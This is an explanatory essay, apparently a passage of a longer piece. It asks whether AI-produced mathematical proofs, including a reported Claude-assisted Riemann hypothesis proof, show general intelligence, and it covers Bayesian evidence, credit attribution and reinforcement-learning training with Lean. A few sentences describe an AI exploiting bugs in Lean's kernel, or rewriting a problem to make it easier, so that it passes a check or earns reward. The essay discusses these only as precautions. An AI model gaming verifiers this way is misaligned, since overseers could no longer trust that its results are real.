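4. So the system could probably learn to reason in any science, which would be a convincing demonstration of general intelligence.

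Szegedy expected formalising and proving to improve each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, and a better translator supplies more statements to learn from. He also warned that the system might be too weak at the start for the loop to begin, train itself on its own mistranslations, get stuck on statements it can never verify, or master one domain and fail to move on to another.

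Szegedy's claim about learning mathematics looks far better now than when he made it. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which he co-wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe amazing progress during 2025 but add that people still checked and corrected the translations. By November, Alpöge and Claude had formalised their entire proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

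The Riemann proof is still not the demonstration Szegedy asked for. He wrote that a system built for strong results in one area is not a general reasoner, and that the test is whether it can learn virtually any area it meets. Breadth within mathematics therefore matters more than the fame of any one result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, and the range of such a collection would be better evidence for applying Szegedy's test than any single theorem.

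The argument extends to a subject beyond mathematics only "once somebody formalises it precisely", and the formalisation has to be right. The first challenge on the Topos Institute's slides is whether the formal version is the same as the original. Number theorists can compare a formal definition of a prime number with the one they have always used, but historians have no such definition of a revolution. In the abstract of his published paper, Szegedy promises general reasoning only in "all domains of mathematics and computer science". In a later interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he similarly limits his hope for models that surpass human scientists to "specialized domains".

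### Questions that nobody can put as axioms

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues from past attempts to formalise human affairs. One was the Prussian Code, which its eighteenth-century drafters intended as a detailed logical structure covering any possible legal situation. The final version took effect in 1794 and had more than 17,000 articles. It left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to go back to the Roman law it was supposed to replace. It also gave no answer in many situations, and since judges were not allowed to rely on earlier decisions, they had to use their own interpretation.

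French courts counted quarter-proofs and eighth-proofs. Their arithmetic was right, but adding was the wrong way to weigh rumours. Voltaire complained that eight pieces of hearsay could add up to a full proof even when all of them repeated one groundless report.

More fundamentally, Kucharski argues that people have to choose some of their starting assumptions. The American Declaration of Independence called it self-evident that all men are created equal. In 1863, with the country at war over slavery, Abraham Lincoln called this a proposition that the nation had yet to prove. No proof assistant could have settled the matter, because the two sides disagreed about which assumptions to start from. Kucharski sees the same problem on a small scale in programming. Testers can check that a model of an epidemic runs and gives consistent predictions, but someone still has to decide whether its assumptions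 are defensible.

This is a strong objection to Szegedy, who relies on formalisation to get from mathematics to other fields. It is a much weaker objection to Bubeck, who hopes that good habits of reasoning will carry over to fields such as biology without anyone formalising them. It also doesn't establish the claim in Kucharski's title. The Prussian judges dealt with the gaps in the code by interpreting it, and language models also work in ordinary language. People can't prove what is fair either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. The relevant test is whether an AI handles such questions about as well as an educated adult does, and a mathematical proof is not evidence either way.

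### Whether insight is computation

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, found a limit to axioms inside mathematics itself. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, that a program could list, and that is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement that is true but that the axioms cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose reasoned roughly as follows:

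1. A computer that does mathematics is equivalent to some such set of axioms, so there is a Gödel statement that it can never prove.
2. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
3. So human mathematical insight is not computation.

The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician sees only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To know that the statement itself is true, the mathematician would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody could be expected to know this for a set of axioms complicated enough to match a human brain. Penrose answered with a more elaborate version of the argument, but few logicians accept it. The comparison with a set of axioms also fits language models poorly, because Gödel's theorem concerns consistent systems and a language model often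 contradicts itself. Alan Turing remarked in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent.

Machine proofs neither strengthen nor weaken this argument. Lucas and Penrose never denied that a computer can prove theorems, and the program in the previous section that tries every string of symbols would eventually prove every provable one. The Riemann proof is a derivation from Lean's axioms, which they always accepted a computer could produce, and it gives no evidence about truths that cannot be derived from those axioms.

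The proof does weaken an idea that often accompanies the argument, that finding a deep proof takes a kind of insight computers lack. If that were so, computers should have got stuck on the hardest problems. A defender can say that the insight came from Alpöge, which depends on who did what, but would also have to find a human source for hundreds of other results. Even a complete refutation of Lucas and Penrose would show only that nothing bars computers from mathematical insight. It would leave open whether a computer with that insight can also do non-mathematical tasks, such as planning a wedding.

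### How far one proof should move an opinion

Since none of these arguments is conclusive, the useful question is how much more confident the proof should make someone that Claude is generally intelligent. Bayes' rule answers it. The confidence afterwards depends on the confidence beforehand and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the proof is if the system is general than if it is not:

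confidence afterwards = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

- p is the confidence beforehand that the system is general.
- a is the probability of such a proof if the system is general.
- b is the probability of such a proof if it is not.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are generally intelligent, so p is 0.2. Suppose a is 0.6, so 120 of the general systems produce a proof of this kind. If b is 0.3, then 240 of the other 800 systems also produce one. If all we know about a system is that it has produced such a proof, the chance that it is general is 120 out of 360, or 0.33. If b is instead 0.03, only 24 of the other systems produce a proof, and the chance rises to 120 out of 144, or 0.83.

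Two people can therefore start with the same opinion, agree completely about general systems, and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about b. The argument over the Riemann hypothesis is mostly about b. If Wang is right that one scale of difficulty covers all fields, a system that isn't general should almost never reach the top of it, so b is tiny. If Granville is right that mathematics is easy for AI, b could be large. The record of earlier systems supports Granville, since Deep Blue and AlphaGo each reached the top of a famously difficult game without being general.

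The probability a that a generally intelligent AI would prove a famous conjecture isn't obviously high. Well-educated adults don't prove famous conjectures, so general intelligence at their level doesn't make such a proof likely. Extraordinary mathematical skill does, but the dispute is over whether an AI gets that skill from general intelligence or from practising mathematics.

Each new theorem should not be counted as independent evidence of general intelligence, because a system that isn't general is quite likely to prove more hard theorems once it has proved one. If one proof has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio for ten proofs is therefore much lower than 1,024, which is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. The tenth proof adds very little to the evidence from the first nine, and a success in an unrelated field would add much more.

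### Why surprise is not the same as evidence

The proof came much earlier than forecasters expected. The 2035 date on Metaculus had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many users there don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". Newspapers disagree about what he meant. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he thought people and AI might solve it by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected no solution before then. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with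 unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven by the end of 2026.

All of these are forecasts of whether or when a proof would arrive. None of them tells us how much likelier a proof was from a general system than from one that isn't. More invented numbers show why this matters, again with a confidence of 0.2 beforehand:

| Probability of a proof if general | If not general | Overall | Confidence afterwards |
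|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.144 | 0.83 |
| 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.33 |

Two forecasters who each give the proof a 10% chance will be equally surprised by it, but one may rightly become 84% confident that the system is general while the other has no reason to change their mind. The proof in the last row is by far the most surprising, but it raises confidence that the system is general only from a fifth to a third.

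Mowshowitz says that someone who expected a proof in 2026 should not change their views much on getting one, and this follows from the formula. If a person was 90% sure of a proof and 20% confident of generality, the proof can raise their confidence in generality to at most about 22% (0.2 divided by 0.9). A proof must therefore be somewhat surprising to change someone's mind much about generality, though even a very surprising proof may not do so.

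In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt joked about a person who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but Apple won't deliver a language-model version of its assistant Siri until 2027. That person would have predicted the proof while expecting AI progress to be very uneven. Litt had bet against a proof by the end of 2026, at even odds, and lost.

After such a miss, it makes sense to revise other forecasts about mathematics. Within a week, bettors on prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

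Even in mathematics, how surprising the results are depends on the question. In an earlier interview for Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Tao expected AI to settle thousands of conjectures within a few years, including a few high-profile ones. He was far off on the date of one theorem but roughly right about the general direction. Finding out whether forecasters have been as wrong about AI in law or medicine would require comparing their forecasts for those fields with what happened.

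## Establishing what the AI did in a mathematical result

How strongly a proof suggests general intelligence depends partly on how much of the work the AI did. "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" could mean that someone typed in the problem and went to lunch, or that a mathematician had all the ideas and Claude filled in the algebra. The Lean file could be the same in both cases. It helps to ask these questions in order:

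1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who found the approach?
3. Who carried it out?
4. Who verified the result?
5. Who can explain it?
6. How many attempts failed?
7. What did it cost?

### What the answers can reveal

The choice of problem matters because a famous problem may be easier than it looks. Scientific American describes an AI proof that eight or fewer loops are enough to cover any network of a certain kind twice over. The proof needed surprisingly few new ideas. AI companies that search the literature for problems their models can solve seem to keep finding easy problems that look hard. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

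Finding an approach to a proof is a different achievement from carrying it out. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that in 2026 Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to produce a version that a computer could check. The work took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped to build the platform that organised it. This was a huge job, but Wiles and others had found the approach decades earlier.

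A result may also come with a paper that experts can hardly use. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (roughly, a consistent way of doing calculus with complex numbers on it). The accompanying paper, produced with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was very poorly written.

Failed attempts matter because even a weak system will solve some problems if it tries enough of them. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems will solve ten on average. A press release about those ten would look the same as one from a system that had tried only ten problems and solved them all. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from Astra, then an unreleased model. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed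 the failures.

Even the cost of those ten results is unclear. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is the total for all ten problems, but Willison took it to mean the cost of each.

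If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, the model may have recalled them rather than solved the problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI researchers advertised mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had actually found the solutions in existing papers.

Testers can guard against this by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. First Proof, a set of research-level challenges, uses questions from mathematicians who have already found the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before those mathematicians solved them. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right on the second batch, in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation,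 instead uses 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have read the answers.

The AI could still have read most of the ideas. Experts who studied OpenAI's ten August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### From olympiad gold to the October release

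In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better, according to Scientific American. OpenAI tested its own model under the students' time limits, without internet access or other tools, and three former medallists graded the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* adds that the company did not disclose the cost per problem. The problems were new, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. But the organisers had chosen problems they knew a talented teenager could solve in a few hours.

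In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for some 80 years. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured a limit on how fast this number grows with n. OpenAI had tried a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was the one it solved. The mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the AI had not credited. So the approach was less original than it first looked, although nobody had used it to settle the conjecture.

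The Navier–Stokes problem is, roughly, whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI's agents proved that it can, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An agent here is a copy of the model that can run programs, look things up and message other copies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the proof came about.

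On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set a new model to work on all the open ones. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

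The agents found the proof, but people decided where to concentrate the effort. The origin of the approach is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that the two methods were similar, although Bubeck denied the rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

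OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate, according to Willison. The 130 billion tokens they wrote for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that rate.

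On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total, and reports of the collection's size differ. The online repository linked from the announcement held 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which left 719. Understanding AI gave a figure of 706, which matches none of these counts. The best count of separate results is 372, because counting manuscripts can count the same theorem more than once.

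The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it apparently failed on about nine in ten. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, makes clear that this is the company's own account. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction from the prompt that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open", but gave no hint about the mathematics.

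Not counting failed attempts, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If each failed attempt took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each family of results, which is still very little for a research result.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at first. According to Zvi, the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, but none with certificates had.

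### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs at which the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how far the count of primes strays from the number a standard formula predicts. For the first trillion whole numbers, for example, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October results showed that the real part of these zeros is always within 3/8 of 1/2.

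Alpöge chose the problem, which he had been planning for since he was a student. Anthropic had already asked Claude to work on it in the summer. That attempt failed, though Anthropic reports that it produced a new partial result about the zeros.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the approach. They built on a 1969 argument by Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution, as (x − 1)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 1. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats. So if the polynomial has degree 300 and each solution accounts for 100 zeros, there are at most three solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious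 way to differentiate a whole number such as 7.

In the letter that Zvi quotes, Alpöge says that he used an analogy with a simplified case to guide the work to the right setting, where a chain of "theta lifts" could take the place of repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says that Claude made tens of such contributions.

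The letter includes a timeline, which Alpöge says Claude compiled. It begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", which Zvi describes as an OpenAI announcement, so a rival company's AI may have supplied part of the starting point. By 20 October Alpöge was trying various methods, including some focused on the distribution of primes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several techniques. A day later they had the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

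Claude seems to have done most of the work in the final stretch. Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the finish. There is reason to be wary of his praise, because he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and denied the cynical explanation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. This is his most convincing statement, because a mathematician would have little reason to invent it.

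The verification does not depend on trusting Alpöge or Claude. His files contain 17,374,215 lines of Lean. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the statement at the top is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had substituted an easier problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed the generalised version for one important family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

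Aaronson warns that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI could exploit such bugs. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the other checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

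The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because of its rules. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, and at least two years must then pass before the institute considers an award.

Nobody can yet fully explain the proof. Alpöge tried generating a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it reached more than 250,000 pages and he considered it too unreadable to publish. He intends to write a proper account himself, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explaining the methods. A human proof may be easier to follow. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different argument without AI, but he says it still has problems.

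The last two questions are hard to answer because press reports give neither the cost of the proof nor the number of failed attempts, apart from the one in the summer. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement didn't specify which Claude version Alpöge had used. So it is hard to tell whether Claude could do something similar next month or this was a rare success.

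### Whether needing a guide counts against Claude

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued in November that the need for a human guide shows that this is not general intelligence. As stated, his argument would also rule out doctoral students, who need supervisors but whose general intelligence nobody doubts.

A better version of the argument is that choosing the right setting took judgement that Claude lacks. Some evidence supports this, since Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in the summer and succeeded in the autumn with Alpöge's guidance. But Anthropic may have improved the model in between, and OpenAI's October results were also available by then. To find out how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem, with the same papers, but without him.

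AI has proved other hard theorems with less help. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how often a computer must look at its data to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in November that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. People chose the conjecture and built the system, but that is much less help than six weeks of collaboration with a number theorist. Most of OpenAI's October results apparently needed only one prompt.

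Nobody chose the problem addressed by Anthropic's partial result on the zeta function. The company had asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found this result instead. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

These cases are a good reply to Marcus about mathematics, but a system that can prove theorems without a guide may still need constant supervision to run a small shop. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports a different argument that Marcus had made in August. That argument relies on people being able to check mathematics, so proofs made without a guide don't weaken it.

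### Proving a theorem and understanding it

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

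The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, doubt that such a result deserves to be called a proof. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could also, in principle, work through a proof themselves, so they didn't have to trust anyone to believe the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want proofs to be intelligible and shareable, and 17 million lines of Lean are hardly either.

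They are right that something valuable is missing. But they also acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the most certain kind. The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem whatever people call the Lean files. "Empty" also seems too strong, because many earlier results that assumed the hypothesis are now theorems too.

Claude's ability to explain the proof matters more for judging Claude than whether mathematicians can already follow it. Someone who understands an argument can usually shorten it, pick out its main idea and say which step would fail if the statement were slightly different. Number theorists could ask Claude to do all three. Early signs are not encouraging, since Alpöge based his account of Claude's contributions on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Aaronson expects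 mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas on their own. If Claude could teach them the proof in a month, that would be evidence of an ability that proof checkers can't test for.

### Asking questions and inventing concepts

Riemann asked the question, but in an 1859 passage that Aaronson quotes, he says he had set aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts". Alpöge and Claude answered it, but they didn't have to come up with the question, the zeta function, or most of the concepts that mathematicians have developed since.

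Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that only inventing concepts would be strong evidence of generality. The view is plausible because people who enter an unfamiliar subject often need concepts that nobody has supplied. For example, a nurse who notices several patients getting worse in the same odd way has to define a case before anyone can count how many there are. A theorem prover starts with a precise statement whose terms other people have already defined.

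Few well-educated adults ever invent a concept that other people adopt, so an AI could have general intelligence without doing so. An AI that invented concepts only in number theory might just be better at number theory. Benson-Tilsen's test would be most informative in a subject far from anything the system had practised.

So far there is little sign of AI passing even the mathematical version. The proof about loops in networks mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts sounds more original, but it seems closer to using a known idea on a very large scale than to inventing a new one. Mathematicians may yet find a new concept in the 17 million lines. If they do, they will probably start using it to solve other problems, which will make its importance much easier to judge.

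## Finding out how the mathematical skill was trained

The Riemann proof is correct however Claude learned mathematics, but its value as evidence about Claude's abilities in other fields depends on the training. A model might become good at mathematics because a program can mark millions of its attempts. Nobody can mark millions of attempts at calming a frightened patient, so the same training would not produce that skill. In that case, a system without general intelligence could quite easily produce a famous proof, and the proof would be weak evidence of general intelligence. It would be much stronger evidence if the training worked just as well without a program to mark the attempts.

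A language model first learns to predict text. Developers may then train it to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, points out that a system trained by imitation has difficulty surpassing the people it imitates. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, avoided this limit by playing tens of millions of games against itself and learning from which side won. Varoquaux expected that the same approach might work in mathematics, because a program can check a proof much as it can check who won a game. He published this 21 months before the Riemann proof, but he thought general superintelligence was still far off.

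### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The equivalent for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the answer right. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem. They differ because chance affects which word comes next.
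2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards, in the simplest case, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group. This is the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.
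5. It repeats all this with other problems.

The formula for the advantage in step 3 is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / deviation

- Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i.
- rᵢ is its reward.
- The mean is the average reward in the group.
- The deviation is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Two rewards are 0.75 from the mean and six are 0.25 from it, so the average square is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

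This calculation divides by the number of attempts when averaging the squares, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some programmers divide by one less than that number, which would give +1.62 and −0.54 here. The choice changes the size of each adjustment but not which attempts the training favours.

A rare success counts for more. If only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt's advantage is +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

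Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a model that had learned to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, the model made more than five million attempts. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

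Bubeck hopes these habits will carry over to other fields. But the reward depended on the final answer and its format, so faulty reasoning that reached the right number received the same reward as sound reasoning.

### When all eight attempts fail

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and the deviation. The formula would then divide zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so every advantage is exactly 0. The model learns nothing from the computing used on the eight attempts. The same happens if all eight are right.

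*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a weakness on hard problems, where most attempts receive no reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time. The most useful problems for training are those the model sometimes solves.

Nobody could have taught Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis by rewarding it only for complete proofs of it, because every attempt would have earned 0 until one succeeded. Claude must have learned mostly from problems that it or people could already solve, and with Alpöge's guidance the skill carried over to a much harder one.

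### How Lean can mark a whole proof

A proof assistant can check proofs when a problem asks for one and comparing final answers doesn't work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean for this.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem rather like a board game. The position is what is already known and what remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that tells Lean to carry out a reasoning step, and Lean rejects invalid moves. Each move loses one point, so a ten-move proof scores −10, higher than a thirty-move proof. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts towards the score. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a search program explores the most promising sequences of moves.

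AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of moves in proofs written by people. It needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Szegedy had worried that a system might train itself on its own mistranslations. Many of the translations didn't match the originals, but this did little harm to learning to prove things, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

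When every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof can also generate variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before returning to the original. On a collection of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem and 43.7% with twelve hours. When it could also train on variants, it solved 58.3%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem. It spent two to three days training on variants for each of the three problems it solved from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

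Its 2026 successor, AlphaProof Nexus, edits Lean files in which people have marked the parts it may change. Some marked parts contain the proof, and others contain a value the system must work out, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Locking the rest of the file is a sensible precaution, because a system that could rewrite the problem might earn its reward by making it easier.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer can be slow, and the checker can have flaws. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares Nexus with another prover, h1, on problems posed by Erdős. On one of them, all of h1's attempts ran into Lean's time limits. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, mentions a flaw, since fixed, that could make Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof. Such a flaw matters more in training than in ordinary use, because training reinforces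 whatever passes the check.

The approach doesn't depend on one company's secret. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports how three other Lean-based systems did on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition with twelve problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve.

### Four features that make this training work

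Mathematics suits this kind of training for four reasons. Checking is certain, because Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't. A failed proof uses up only computing time, so a system can make many attempts. The statement, the definitions and the axioms settle what counts as a proof, so no information is missing. And new problems are practically unlimited; AlphaProof had 80 million. Other fields have only some of these features.

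| Field | Certain checking | Cheap attempts | Complete information | Unlimited new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Partly, since tests can miss faults | Yes for puzzles, less so for large systems | Yes for puzzles, but customers are often vague | Yes |
| Medicine | Sometimes, often after years | No | No | No |
| Law | Rarely | Yes for drafts, no for trials | No | Yes, but without agreed answers |
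| Robotics | Often | Only in simulation | No | Only in simulation |

Coding comes closest to mathematics, because a program can check a model's code by running it on test cases, as Guo and colleagues did for programming puzzles in 2025. They made much less progress on larger software engineering tasks, because each check took so long that they did little reinforcement learning there. Since then, according to Understanding AI, programmers have increasingly described the code they want and let AI agents write it. So slow checks may only delay progress, if developers can speed them up or afford the computing they require.

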